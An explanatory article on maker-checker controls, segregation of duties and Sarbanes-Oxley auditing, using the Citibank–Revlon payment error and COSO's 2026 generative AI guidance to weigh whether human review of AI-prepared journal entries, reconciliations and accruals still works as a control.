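# Maker-checker controls and segregation of duties when AI prepares the work

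## Two-person checks and how Sarbanes-Oxley audits test them

A maker-checker control requires one party to prepare an item, such as a payment, journal entry or accounting estimate, and a different party to check it before it takes effect. Bankers often call this the four-eyes principle. It is one form of segregation of duties, which divides authorization, custody, recording and reconciliation so that no one party controls a whole transaction. Companies use both to prevent accounting errors and theft. At larger U.S. public companies, outside auditors test every year whether such controls work.

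For most of the history of two-person checks, the preparer and the reviewer were both people. AI systems now draft reconciliations, code invoices and propose journal entries, and the person who used to prepare the work may only review it. Accountants and auditors disagree about whether the control still works in that arrangement. Much of the disagreement is about what the second person was meant to do and what auditors accept as proof that he or she did it.

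### Four duties in one supplier payment

Suppose a manufacturer owes a packaging supplier $48,000. The plant manager authorizes the payment, confirming that the plant ordered and received the goods. A clerk in accounts payable records it by entering the invoice in the ledger. The treasury team has custody, meaning only its members can release money from the company's bank account. At the end of the month, an accountant who does none of these jobs reconciles the ledger with the bank statement by comparing them and investigating any differences.

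Fraud is easier when one person holds two of the duties. A clerk who can both authorize and record can invent a supplier and approve its invoices. Treasury pays in good faith, and the ledger matches the bank statement, so the reconciliation does not reveal the fraud. A treasurer who also does the reconciling can send money to her own account and explain the gap for months as a payment still in transit. Neither scheme takes much skill, but both are much harder when the thief needs a colleague's help.

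Separating duties can fail to catch an honest error. Suppose the clerk types $84,000 into the ledger instead of $48,000, and treasury pays that amount. The month-end reconciliation finds no discrepancy because the bank statement also shows $84,000. Someone has to compare the payment with the supplier's invoice to find the mistake. Adding more people who look only at the ledger would not help, because a check can reveal only errors that show up in the comparison it makes.

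A second person guards against mistakes by the first and against fraud by one person acting alone. This protection fails if the two conspire or if a senior manager orders both to ignore a problem. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the nonprofit that Congress created to oversee audits of public companies, sets the standard for auditing a company's internal controls. That standard, *AS 2201*, lists collusion, management override and lapses of judgment as inherent limitations of internal control.

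The PCAOB does not insist on segregation of duties if another control would stop or find the misstatement. A company with three people in its accounting office cannot divide four duties very far, so the PCAOB accepts that it may use alternative controls, which the auditor then has to evaluate. For example, the owner might read every line of the bank statement each month.

### The COSO framework and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

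Most US public companies organize their controls around a framework from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a joint body of five accounting and finance associations. The current version is COSO's *Internal Control—Integrated Framework* (2013), which COSO applied to generative AI in guidance it issued in 2026. The framework has five components:

- the control environment, meaning the integrity, competence and oversight that people at the top establish;
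- risk assessment, in which the company works out what could go wrong;
- control activities, the actual checks, approvals and reconciliations;
- information and communication, which covers the data that people need to run the controls;
- monitoring activities, by which the company finds out whether the controls still work.

These five carry over from COSO's 1992 framework. According to IAS Plus's *Challenges and leading practices related to implementing COSO's "Internal Control — Integrated Framework"*, the 2013 version added a requirement that companies judge whether 17 principles are present and functioning before they call their internal control effective. Under principle 10, which belongs to control activities, a company chooses and develops controls that reduce its risks to an acceptable level, and it must consider segregation of duties when it does. The Government Accountability Office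 (GAO) follows a parallel scheme for federal agencies and also placed segregation of duties under principle 10 in the 2014 edition of its standards.

COSO's framework is not legally binding, but it matters in practice because of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act covers internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), the processes that give reasonable assurance that a company's financial statements are reliable. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify each annual and quarterly report, including statements about the controls behind it. Section 404(a) requires management to assess each year whether ICFR is effective, and Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to examine the same controls and report on them. Management and the auditor must both use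 the same recognized framework, usually COSO's.

Many small and newly listed companies are already exempt from section 404(b), and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wants to exempt many more. In May 2026 it proposed raising the threshold for "large accelerated filers", which would still need the auditor's opinion, from $700 million of publicly held shares to $2 billion (National Law Review, *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*, 2026). The SEC estimates that about 81% of reporting companies would fall below the new threshold, though they account for only about 6.5% of the market's public float (Mondaq, *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*).

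SEC Chairman Paul Atkins argues that lighter rules would make being a public company more attractive. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, told the SEC in a comment letter that he supports a simpler system but not this proposal. He argued that Congress meant the lighter treatment of young companies as a temporary on-ramp, and that the proposal would make it a permanent default. Final rules may come in early 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026). If the proposal is adopted, most companies will have only the certifications and management's own assessment, and no outside auditor will give an opinion on whether their reviewers actually check the work.

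### Deficiencies and material weaknesses

A control deficiency exists when the design or operation of a control does not allow staff, in their ordinary work, to prevent or detect misstatements in time. Under the PCAOB's definition, a deficiency in design means that a necessary control is missing, or that an existing one would not meet its objective even if everyone followed it perfectly. One example is the clerk who can approve a supplier he invented. A deficiency in operation means that a sound control is not carried out as designed, or that the person performing it lacks the authority or competence to do it properly.

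Because the PCAOB's definition refers to competence, a control is deficient in operation if the controller signs every reconciliation on time but does not understand the account.

A material weakness is a deficiency, or a group of them, that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement getting through to the annual or interim financial statements. "Material" means, roughly, large or important enough to matter to an investor. No misstatement needs to have occurred, because the PCAOB tells auditors to judge severity by whether one could reasonably happen and how large it could be. Several small deficiencies that affect the same account can add up to a material weakness. If there is even one material weakness, management cannot call its internal control over financial reporting effective, and the auditor has to issue an adverse opinion. A control may fail now and then and still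 count as effective, because the law requires only reasonable assurance.

### How an auditor tests a control

The auditor works from the top down, starting with the financial statements and asking which accounts could contain a material misstatement and how it might get there. The auditor then chooses which controls to test. Often the auditor does a walkthrough, following one transaction from its origin to the ledger and questioning the people who handle it. For the $48,000 payment, the auditor would sit with the plant manager, the payables clerk, the treasury team and the accountant in turn, looking at the same screens and documents they use.

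To test a control's design, auditors ask whether it would prevent or detect a material misstatement if competent people with the right authority carried it out exactly as written. A rule that two people must approve every payment may pass, but a rule that lets the same two people create new suppliers probably should not, at least where nobody else ever looks at the supplier list.

Testing operation means finding out whether the control ran as designed and whether the person who ran it was up to the job. The PCAOB ranks the available evidence from weakest to strongest:

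1. inquiry, or asking people what they do;
2. observation, or watching them do it;
3. inspection of documents, such as the signed approval;
4. re-performance, or doing the control again independently and comparing the results.

Inquiry alone is never sufficient to show that a control is effective. An auditor also cannot infer from error-free accounts that a control works, because there may have been no errors for it to find.

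The amount of evidence an auditor needs depends on the risk associated with the control. The PCAOB's risk factors include changes in transaction volume, the competence of the people involved, how much judgment the control requires, and whether a person or a program performs it. Management review controls, in which a person reads a document such as a reconciliation or an estimate to look for misstatements, are the hardest to test. A signature on the document doesn't show what the reviewer looked for, or even that they opened it.

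A control can operate every month and still miss a material misstatement. Its level of precision is how small a misstatement it would reliably catch. Suppose the finance director compares each month's packaging expense with the budget and investigates any difference above $100,000. Twenty false invoices of $48,000, spread over a year, come to $960,000, or about $80,000 a month, so the director never sees a difference large enough to investigate. If $900,000 is material for this company, twelve properly performed reviews have missed a material misstatement. Companies sometimes cite a high-level review like this to compensate for a weakness in a lower-level control, such as the clerk with too many permissions. The PCAOB allows this only if the review is precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material.

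The information a control uses must also be right. If a report omits one of the company's plants, a finance director who reviews it will not find a false invoice from that plant, however carefully they read. The PCAOB has auditors consider how far a control relies on other controls, including those over the company's computer systems. Its example is a program that calculates interest income from a table of rates. If a rate in the table is wrong, the program will calculate the wrong interest every time it uses that rate, even though it is working as designed. An auditor who relies on a review therefore also needs some reason to believe the report, from testing either the report itself or the controls that produce it.

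### Why one test can do for a program

Many checks involve no person. Accounting software can refuse to pay an invoice unless it matches a purchase order and a delivery record. Given the same input and settings, the software does the same thing every time. Auditors can therefore use a "test of one", in which they run one example of each relevant case (a matching invoice goes through, a mismatched one does not) and draw a conclusion about the whole year, provided that nobody changed the program or its settings during that time.

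A reviewer may be careful in March and exhausted at year-end, so the auditor has to test a sample of the reviewer's work. The PCAOB fixes no sample sizes, but audit firms commonly take 25 items or more for a control that people perform daily. If a reviewer skips the check in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that 25 randomly chosen items include no skipped checks is (1 − *p*)^25. For *p* = 9%, this is a little under 10%, so 25 clean items give the auditor about 90% confidence that the reviewer skips the check less than 9% of the time. That is weaker assurance than many people would guess, and it assumes that the auditor can tell a skipped check from a performed one.

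The PCAOB lets auditors test automated controls less than once a year, through what it calls benchmarking. The auditor tests the control once to set a baseline, and in later years may conclude that it still works without repeating that test. To do so, the auditor must verify that the control has not changed, and the general controls over program changes, access and computer operations must be effective and continue to be tested. Benchmarking suits a stable program that the auditor can match to a defined piece of code, and it suits purchased software especially well when the vendor does not let customers alter the source code. The auditor cannot rely on the baseline indefinitely, because changes in the data can make a control ineffective. In the Board's example, a control that assumes a file contains only positive amounts stops working when someone begins posting credits to the account.

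The allowance depends on the software behaving the same way every time. A large language model may give different answers to the same question, and its vendor may replace it between quarters, so it does not automatically qualify for the treatment auditors give a matching rule, even though both are software.

### What changes on 15 December 2026

Amendments to AS 2201 take effect on 15 December 2026. They change the paragraph on planning the audit and add a new one at the end of the main text, but leave the parts described above unchanged. The PCAOB (2024) adopted them as part of a larger package around QC 1000, a standard for audit firms' quality control over their own work. The PCAOB (2025) then postponed the package by a year because it had information that some firms would not be ready. In September the PCAOB (2026) trimmed QC 1000 to cut compliance costs, and the SEC approved the trimmed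 version on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026).

The rules for testing a company's controls do not change, but auditors may face slightly more pressure to apply them properly. A companion standard, the PCAOB's *AS 2901*, covers what auditors must do when they discover deficiencies in their own work after issuing a report. Under QC 1000 as amended, a firm that finds such a deficiency must look for similar ones in its other audits only if the deficiency did or could leave a conclusion without enough evidence, or make the overall conclusion wrong. A firm that accepted signatures alone as proof of an important review at one client could well have to check its other audits for the same problem.

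### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

In August 2020 Citibank was the administrative agent for a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, so it collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. On 11 August it intended to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent about $894 million of its own money, the full outstanding principal on a loan that did not mature until 2023. Midpage's *In re Citibank August 11* (2022), a summary of the later appeal, attributes this to a data-entry error, and Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) calls it a "fat finger" mistake. Neither label is quite accurate, because both suggest a slip of the hand.

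The interest payment was part of a loan restructuring, and Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no direct way to process it. As Dickinson Law explains, staff had to enter the transaction as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan and divert the principal to an internal "wash account" so that it would stay in the bank.

Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the case in federal court in New York, described in his February 2021 findings how the payment got through. Citibank used a six-eye procedure, which adds a third person to the usual two. One person entered the payment, another checked it, and a third gave final approval. To keep the principal inside the bank, the user had to enter the wash account in three separate fields, as the bank's own manual explained. All three people believed that the field labelled for principal was enough. The first filled in only that field. The second checked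 the entry and saw what he expected. The third agreed that the principal was going to the wash account and told them to proceed.

Flexcube then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't state the amount. Since $7.8 million in interest was supposed to leave the bank, the warning would have been true even if they had done everything right, so it gave them no reason to stop.

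On paper, this control was stronger than most because it used three people instead of two, and they didn't all work for the same company. The first two worked for a contractor in India, and the third was a Citibank manager in Delaware. There was no collusion and no sign that anyone was lazy. The check failed because each of them relied on his own understanding of the software, and all three had the same mistaken understanding.

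Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three people has a 1 in 20 chance of misunderstanding the screen. If their misunderstandings are independent, the chance that all three misunderstand it at once is 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20, or 1 in 8,000. If they all learned the software the same way and so share any misunderstanding, the chance is 1 in 20, and the second and third approvals give no protection against this error. The bank needed to know how likely the checker was to miss a mistake given that the maker had already made it, and it could not learn that by counting approvers.

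The Revlon case was about who owned the money, not about Citibank's ICFR, but the payment illustrates what an auditor could miss. An auditor inspecting the documents would have found every approval present and in the right order. The control might also have passed a test of design, given the manual. The weakness was the competence of the people performing the control. To see it, an auditor would have needed to re-perform the entry using the manual or question the three men closely about the fields.

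Citibank noticed the mistake the next day and sent recall notices. It got back about $385 million, according to Midpage, but other lenders kept roughly $500 million. Judge Furman ruled in their favor, partly because he thought they could reasonably believe that a bank as sophisticated as Citibank would not send nearly a billion dollars by accident. The federal appeals court in New York overturned that ruling in 2022.

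A useful second check required someone to start from the amount the bank meant to pay, which was $7.8 million. It did not require a more senior approver or a fourth one. The total about to go to the lenders was more than a hundred times the intended amount. Anyone who compared the two figures could have stopped the payment without knowing anything about the three fields, provided that the software or a colleague had shown them the total before the money left.

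## The view that AI-prepared work fits existing controls

Many accountants think companies already have the rules they need for AI-prepared work. Internal controls have always been designed for preparers who might be wrong. A junior accountant can misread an invoice, copy last month's figure or simply guess, and the reviewer cannot see the junior's thinking. So the reviewer treats the reconciliation as a claim and compares it with the bank statement. The reviewer can make the same comparison when an AI system prepares the reconciliation.

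The chief executive and chief financial officer still certify the company's reports and remain responsible for them, even when AI drafts the underlying entries. In CFO Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*, Kenneth Paqvalén, finance chief of the accounting-software company Aptitude, says that if AI produces a wrong number, "it's still my name on the financial statements."

Another argument for this view is practical: auditors already know how to test whether a control would stop a misstatement and whether people carried it out. *Reviewing AI in Finance Processes*, a guide from the audit firm BDO, similarly advises controllers to ask what risk an AI tool poses and which control addresses it, as they would for a script or a spreadsheet. A separate rulebook for AI would give a company two sets of controls over the same accounts, and someone would have to decide which set governs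 a journal entry that a person and a chatbot wrote together.

COSO takes this view in its February 2026 guidance, and so do several large audit firms. A committee of Financial Executives International (FEI), one of COSO's five sponsors, has written its own framework for AI in ICFR. The committee's members are controllers and chief accounting officers at large public companies. According to *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?*, an article in FEI Daily, COSO's 2013 framework and the Sarbanes-Oxley requirements "remain sound", although they were not designed for AI systems that make or influence reporting decisions.

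The FEI committee recommends that companies test an AI system's output rather than try to audit its inner workings. It suggests human review, performance tests, comparison between models, and monitoring of the output data, alone or in combination. It also covers how to decide which AI systems fall within Sarbanes-Oxley testing and how to resolve outliers.

These organizations have reasons to favor keeping existing controls. Companies would rather not rebuild them, audit firms sell advice on adapting them, and FEI sells its framework for $195. The organizations are also connected, since FEI sponsors COSO and one of the five people who wrote COSO's guidance works at the audit firm Ernst & Young. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected parties, though the argument may still be right.

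### COSO's guidance of February 2026

*Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett et al., 2026) examines what each of the 2013 framework's 17 principles requires when a company uses generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or code. COSO had earlier done the same for robotic process automation, in which software bots follow fixed rules.

The guidance sorts uses of AI by what the system does, because product names change too quickly to be useful. It has eight capability types:

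- data extraction and ingestion, such as reading the fields on a supplier's invoice;
- data transformation and integration, such as putting several carriers' shipping data into one format;
- automated transaction processing and reconciliation, such as matching invoices to purchase orders;
- workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution, in which an AI agent might pull the trial balance, run reconciliations, chase exceptions and assemble a package for review;
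- judgment, forecasting and insight generation, such as a cash flow forecast;
- monitoring and continuous review, such as a search for duplicate suppliers;
- knowledge retrieval and summarization, such as a digest of a new regulation;
- human–AI collaboration, mostly through chat.

The risks differ by type. A poor scan can make an extraction system misread a figure, and every later step then uses the wrong figure. In transaction processing, one bad setting can misclassify every entry that passes through. A single product often combines several types. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) advises companies to review the whole process as well as each part, because some errors arise only when data passes from one step to the next.

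Emett and his co-authors also list five characteristics of generative AI that should shape any control over it. Its output is probabilistic, so it can be wrong while sounding certain. It changes often, because vendors update models and users rewrite their prompts. It scales easily, which multiplies errors as well as good work. It is easy to start using, so employees may do so without telling anyone. It can also help to control other AI, for instance when a company compares the answers of several independent models.

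Because AI output can be wrong even when it sounds confident, the paper recommends that controls treat it as "claims requiring validation", which is how a good reviewer already treats a colleague's work.

Each AI tool should have a named owner who is responsible for its objectives, risks and controls and has the authority to change it. The owner also has to understand the tool. "Assigning ownership without capability invites failure," the authors write. The company should first ask whether it needs generative AI at all. A plain rule may match invoices more reliably, and the auditor can still check it with a test of one.

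Under principle 10, on choosing control activities, the guidance calls for human corroboration in proportion to the risk. The company should consider how much damage an error could do, how fast the damage could spread and how hard it would be to notice. An AI-drafted comment on why travel costs rose, which a manager will read and edit, needs little checking. An agent that posts accruals (expenses recorded before the invoice arrives) needs much more, because its errors reach the accounts at once and may recur every month. Where the stakes are high, the guidance suggests that AI assist and a person decide.

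In one of their examples, an accounting team used AI to estimate accruals from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the system did not detect the change and stopped recording the monthly accrual. The team found the omission in its month-end variance analysis, which compares actual figures with expected ones. The close took longer than usual, and the omission contributed to an adjustment the following month. The team then added alerts for changes in billing patterns, a controller's review of the accrual logic at every close, and thresholds that trigger an investigation.

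The example supports the case for existing controls, since an ordinary variance analysis caught the AI's mistake. But the guidance gives no amounts, and such an analysis catches a missing accrual only if it is precise enough. A supplier with small bills could have been missing from the accounts for months.

COSO's publication on generative AI does not amend the 2013 framework. KPMG explains that it is guidance on applying that framework, with neither required controls nor a complete list of risks. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* recommends treating it as building on the framework, "not as a prescriptive rulebook". Management therefore still judges its controls against the 2013 framework. Skipping a suggested control is not in itself a deficiency, and a company that adopts all of them could still have a material weakness.

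Deloitte does think managers and auditors must get used to variable results and monitor a system continuously instead of checking it at one point in time.

### Reliance and non-reliance

The part of COSO's guidance that matters most for financial reporting is a short passage on reliance. Under that passage, management relies on AI when it uses AI output as part of its evidence that an ICFR control is well designed or works in practice. Emett and his co-authors call this a working definition and illustrate it with journal entries.

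In one example of reliance, AI matches journal entries to supporting documents, and management approves the posting using only the AI's output. In an example of non-reliance, AI suggests the matches, but the control owner redoes the matching for all or a sample of the items and documents the review and approval. The software could be identical in both cases, and the difference is whether the reviewer looks at anything beyond the AI's output.

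Suppose the AI reads the packaging supplier's $48,000 invoice as $84,000 and drafts an entry for that amount. The approval screen shows the entry, the supplier's name, the invoice amount as the AI read it, and the word "matched". The two amounts agree because both come from the same misreading. A careful reviewer who sees only this screen will probably approve the entry, and so will a second. Anyone who opens the invoice can see the mistake in seconds.

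A reviewer who works only from the AI's output inherits its errors. He may notice something odd, such as an unfamiliar supplier, but his approval is poor evidence that the match is right. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, so COSO applies the usual ICFR evidence standards to the AI itself. The company must document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose the items it tested and handled exceptions, and keep enough evidence to show that the control is sound and has operated. If the company does not rely on the AI, it may need less.

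Under AS 2201, an auditor who relies on a finance director's review of a report also needs a reason to believe the report. COSO asks for the same thing when an AI system produces the report, which is a good argument that the existing framework can accommodate AI as a preparer.

COSO's examples of evidence about the AI include confidence scores, accuracy dashboards and logs, and KPMG points out that companies will have to validate these too. The system that misread the invoice, for example, might have given the $84,000 figure a high confidence score.

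COSO's dividing line is less clear when the control owner re-performs only a sample. Suppose an agent matches 400 entries in a month and gets eight wrong, and the owner re-performs 40 chosen at random. The sample has about a 57% chance of including at least one of the eight. The other 360 entries reach the ledger without anyone checking the documents behind them. COSO classes this as non-reliance, although the company depends on the AI for those 360 entries.

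A defender of the guidance could answer that the sample gives management its own evidence of how often the AI is wrong, and that an owner who finds a bad match should check more entries. That is a fair answer for the months when she finds one, but in the other 43% of months the sample is clean and she has no particular reason to look further.

A company can also start relying on the AI without deciding to. If the control owner opens the documents in March but reads only the "matched" column during the year-end rush, the company is then relying on the AI and may not have the evidence it needs to do so.

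### Three ways to divide the work

Companies already combine people and AI in several ways, and the arrangement determines who counts as the preparer. The table covers three common arrangements for a journal entry.

| Arrangement | Preparer | Check before posting | What needs testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accountant drafts with a chatbot | The accountant | A second person reviews | The review, much as before, and whether the accountant checks the draft |
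| An agent prepares and an accountant approves | The agent | The accountant reviews | The review and what the accountant can see; also the agent, if the accountant relies on its output |
| An agent prepares and posts | The agent | No person reviews the entry | The agent, its settings, changes to them, and the controls that look for errors afterwards |

When an accountant uses a chatbot to draft an entry, checks the draft and submits it to a reviewer, two people still look at the entry. BDO considers that an auditor can often test such a process in the traditional way. That depends on the accountant checking the draft against the invoice. If she submits it unread, the AI is effectively the preparer, and only the reviewer has checked the entry, even though the company's records show two human checks.

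When an agent creates and submits an entry and one accountant approves it, the agent has taken over the preparer's job and the company has lost a human check. The clerk who used to code the invoice also had to read it, and might have spotted a duplicate bill before any reviewer saw the entry. BDO advises auditors to find out what the AI does, what the reviewer can see, whether anyone can change the data, and whether the review is more than a sign-off. If an outside vendor runs the agent, the auditor may also want a SOC 1 report, which is an independent auditor's examination of the service provider's controls that affect its customers' financial reporting.

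Paqvalén wants this human approval step for AI-prepared journals before a company considers anything more autonomous. Approving this work is demanding for the accountants who remain. Jake Shuster, finance chief of Garner Health, told CFO Upside that his company uses Anthropic's Claude for everything from bank reconciliations to the monthly close. Garner has nearly 750 employees and four people in accounting, who Shuster says still need the expertise "to understand what good looks like". Garner is private, so it does not need an auditor's opinion on its ICFR.

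If an agent both prepares and posts an entry, no maker-checker control operates on that entry. The arrangement can still fit the existing framework because the PCAOB accepts alternative controls. COSO's guidance includes an example in which an agent posts a reconciliation match without review when its confidence is above a tested threshold. The auditor then has to test the agent's accuracy, who can change its settings, what happens to the items it refers to people, and whether later checks such as reconciliations would catch its errors. Testing a single instance, as auditors can for a conventional automated control, isn't enough if the agent is a language model.

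People who hold this view disagree about how far to take it. BDO says automated journal entries, invoice approvals and accounting estimates with little oversight deserve the most caution. Irina Berkon, finance chief of the blockchain company Metallicus, would let an AI system prepare or initiate a payment request but not automatically approve and execute the payment. She told CFO Upside that large or unusual payments should still require human approval or several independent authorizations.

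In any of these arrangements, a company that finds a series of miscoded invoices will probably rewrite the agent's prompt. KPMG reminds companies to also ask whether the errors reveal a control deficiency. A better prompt helps with future invoices, but it does not show whether a material misstatement could have gotten past the controls last quarter.

### The PCAOB's position

The PCAOB's *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (July 2024) summarizes what the staff heard about generative AI from auditors, mainly at larger firms, and from several companies. Firms said that an employee who uses an AI tool on an audit remains responsible for the result, and that supervisors must review AI-assisted work as diligently as any other. Some firms also thought that companies' use of AI could amplify existing risks, including those around segregation of duties. The companies used AI for first drafts and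 for simple, repetitive work such as preparing reconciliations, but worried that opaque tools with inconsistent output would be hard to audit.

The firms added that they did not see PCAOB standards as an obstacle to using AI in audits. These comments are consistent with the view that existing controls are enough. But the document records opinions from an early stage of the technology, and the staff noted that it was neither a rule nor a statement of the Board.

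Firms have had little formal direction since. The PCAOB has amended its standards on technology-assisted analysis, but CalCPA, California's society of accountants, notes that the changes do not cover AI specifically. It says firms assume the older standards allow AI if they validate the results. In November 2025, PCAOB board member Christina Ho said the agency had fallen behind, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). She wanted principle-based guidance for audit firms on model validation, documentation and quality control.

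The Board got new leadership in February 2026 and asked the public what its priorities should be. Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* reports that George Botic, who had been acting chair, specifically invited comments on updating audit standards for the growing use of AI in financial reporting. Auditors asked for regular guidance on AI, and the Texas Society of CPAs proposed a "rapid response" group to issue it. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) quotes a letter from the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The agency listed management review among the areas with "persistent evidence of audit challenges". Auditors were already struggling to test human review before AI took over much of the preparation.

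By November 2026 the PCAOB still had no project to write a standard on AI. Its agenda page, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, lists a research project on how companies and auditors use new technology. The staff also plan guidance on how a company's use of "super intelligence" in financial reporting affects its audit, and on auditors' own use of it. The SEC now uses this term for AI under Executive Order 14434, as National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* explains, and the PCAOB has adopted it. The PCAOB gives no date for the guidance.

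The Board has neither endorsed nor rejected the view that existing controls are enough. A company that sorts its controls by COSO's reliance test therefore cannot yet be sure that its auditor, or a PCAOB inspector who later examines the audit, will sort them the same way.

### How much review is enough

One objection to COSO's guidance is that it calls for human checking in proportion to risk but never defines adequate review. One company could re-perform five matches a month and another, with the same agent and similar accounts, could re-perform five hundred, and both could claim to be following the guidance.

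For transaction processing, the guidance suggests metrics that include the percentage of automatic postings within tolerance, the age of unresolved exceptions, and the rates at which people reverse or override the AI. For forecasts and other judgments, its metrics include the percentage of decisions with a reviewer's sign-off, which doesn't show how carefully the reviewer checked the work.

An override rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the AI is wrong. Suppose reviewers correct 1% of an agent's entries. The agent might be wrong 1% of the time, with reviewers catching every error, or wrong 10% of the time, with reviewers catching one error in ten. The override rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, 9% of the entries reach the ledger with errors.

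COSO's defenders can reply that proportionality is deliberate because the guidance applies to organizations of every kind. A re-performance rate that suits a bank's derivatives would be excessive for a charity's postage. The 2013 framework sets no number for reviews of human work either. KPMG observes that because practice is still evolving, COSO focuses on what a reliable state requires and does not prescribe how to reach it. A fixed minimum, such as 25 items, could also lead reviewers to check that many and no more.

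That is a good answer to anyone who wants one number for every company. It is less convincing against the more modest demand that each company decide what share of errors its reviewers should catch and then check whether they do. COSO comes closest to this under principle 16, where Emett and his co-authors suggest periodically reviewing how effective the people who operate controls are, but they do not explain how to measure this. For the AI, by contrast, they ask for accuracy tests before and after deployment and continuous monitoring for drift.

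## The view that approval without understanding is only a signature

COSO asks people to approve AI-prepared work, but its guidance doesn't specify what they must understand first. Some sceptics, including academics, consultants and an insurance broker, think this omission can make the control worthless. In their view, a second person's approval has value only if that person could have rejected the entry and can explain why she approved it.

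The argument is strongest for estimates. A reviewer can check a matched invoice by opening it, without knowing how the AI read it. But an accrual for work a supplier has not yet billed has no invoice behind it, so the reviewer has to judge the assumptions, such as how many shipments went out and at what price. If she doesn't know which assumptions the AI made, she can judge only whether the total looks normal, which won't catch many of the wrong ones.

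She could have questioned a human preparer. He might have told her that he used November's freight rates because December's had not arrived, and she might have known that December's were higher. FEI Daily describes traceable accountability, in which a person reviews and a person approves, as a founding principle of ICFR. The sceptics object that the trail now ends at a model. Sampath (2026), in *When AI Writes the Number*, points out that a model "cannot walk an auditor through its reasoning". *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) describes a similar problem in academic peer review, where a reviewer may remain formally responsible for a judgment that he or she cannot explain or defend.

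### Six gaps in the law's assumptions

Alex Li makes the most systematic version of the argument in a 2026 paper on AI agents and Sections 302 and 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Li lists the assumptions in the Act, the PCAOB's standards and COSO's framework about the people who produce the accounts, and finds six places where an AI agent violates them. Li then sketches three ways these gaps could become material weaknesses and proposes extensions to the COSO framework for agents. This method can show that an assumption no longer holds, but not that the accounts are less accurate as a result. Each gap is also only as serious as the assumption behind it, and some of those assumptions had stopped being true long before AI.

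Accounting software was already operating controls when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and auditors have rules for testing it, which conflicts with the assumption that humans design, operate and monitor controls. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper subtitled "What About all the Spreadsheets?", dealt with error-prone software in Section 404 reporting years before chatbots. Many of the sceptics borrow their idea from Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which starts from even older technologies, autopilots and nuclear plants.

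Orr (2026), in *Sarbanes Oxley and the AI governance gap*, makes the point more persuasively. Orr, who handles directors' and officers' liability at the insurance broker WTW, writes that the Act assumed people would make the material decisions. A matching rule applies a decision somebody made once, while an agent that estimates accruals makes a new decision every month. Even this has some precedent, since banks have long used statistical models to estimate loan losses.

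Li's second assumption is that a company can identify who operates each control. CAalley's *AI Agents Are Undermining SOX, And CISOs Are On The Hook* (2026), an opinion article about security chiefs, describes companies whose agents run on shared credentials, have no clear owner and have more access than they need. This is a serious weakness, but badly managed scripts have it too. A company can fix it by giving the agent its own login and a named owner.

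Li's third assumption differs between two versions of the paper. The version that appears to be earlier assumes that control activities are deterministic, observable and reproducible. Language models, unlike ordinary programs, are not deterministic, but human reviewers have never been either, and an auditor can respond by testing more items. The other version drops determinism and assumes only that an auditor can reconstruct the evidence, which is easier to defend.

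PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* suggests testing controls by picking one agent-executed transaction at random and reconstructing it from initiation to recording, in every system involved. A company with good logs could pass, but CAalley's article argues that logs show what an agent did, not why. Asking the agent afterwards doesn't help much. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) treats such explanations as invented after the fact and would accept only records that the surrounding systems captured at the time.

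People invent reasons after the fact too. A controller who explains in March why she chose a 3% allowance in December is reconstructing her reasons from memory. But an auditor can question her further, ask a colleague the same question separately, and judge whether she knows the business. Logging the agent's inputs and model version gives the auditor some of the same evidence, but probably not the part that matters most for an estimate.

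The CAalley article also warns that a control that worked in the first quarter can fail unnoticed in the second because of a reworded prompt, a retrained model or a change in the incoming data. Companies already control changes to ordinary software, including vendor updates. Prompts are harder to control because anyone in the accounting department may be able to rewrite one, although that was also true of spreadsheet formulas.

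### What the chief executive certifies

Li's central argument is that agents create "epistemic opacity" in the chain of certification. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, defines the term as a decision-maker's inability to survey, in time, the steps that lead from a known input to a known good output. In Li's earlier version, when a chief executive cannot meaningfully evaluate how an agent decides, the certification "becomes epistemically attenuated", meaning that it gives investors less information than it used to. In the later version, Li claims only that the certification "may be attenuated", and only when material reporting processes depend on the opaque logic.

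Section 302 requires officers to certify that, based on their knowledge, the report contains no material untruth and the financial statements fairly present the company's condition. The less an officer knows, the easier it is for her to sign that statement honestly. The Act compensates by also requiring officers to certify, without the knowledge qualifier, that they are responsible for the internal controls and have evaluated whether those controls work.

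The sceptics' point applies to the second statement. If the control over accruals is a reviewer who cannot tell a good estimate from a bad one, counting her approvals does little to test whether the control works. Orr thinks AI may change what counts as a "reasonable basis" for certifying, and that officers who rely on tools nobody has validated or monitored may face closer scrutiny.

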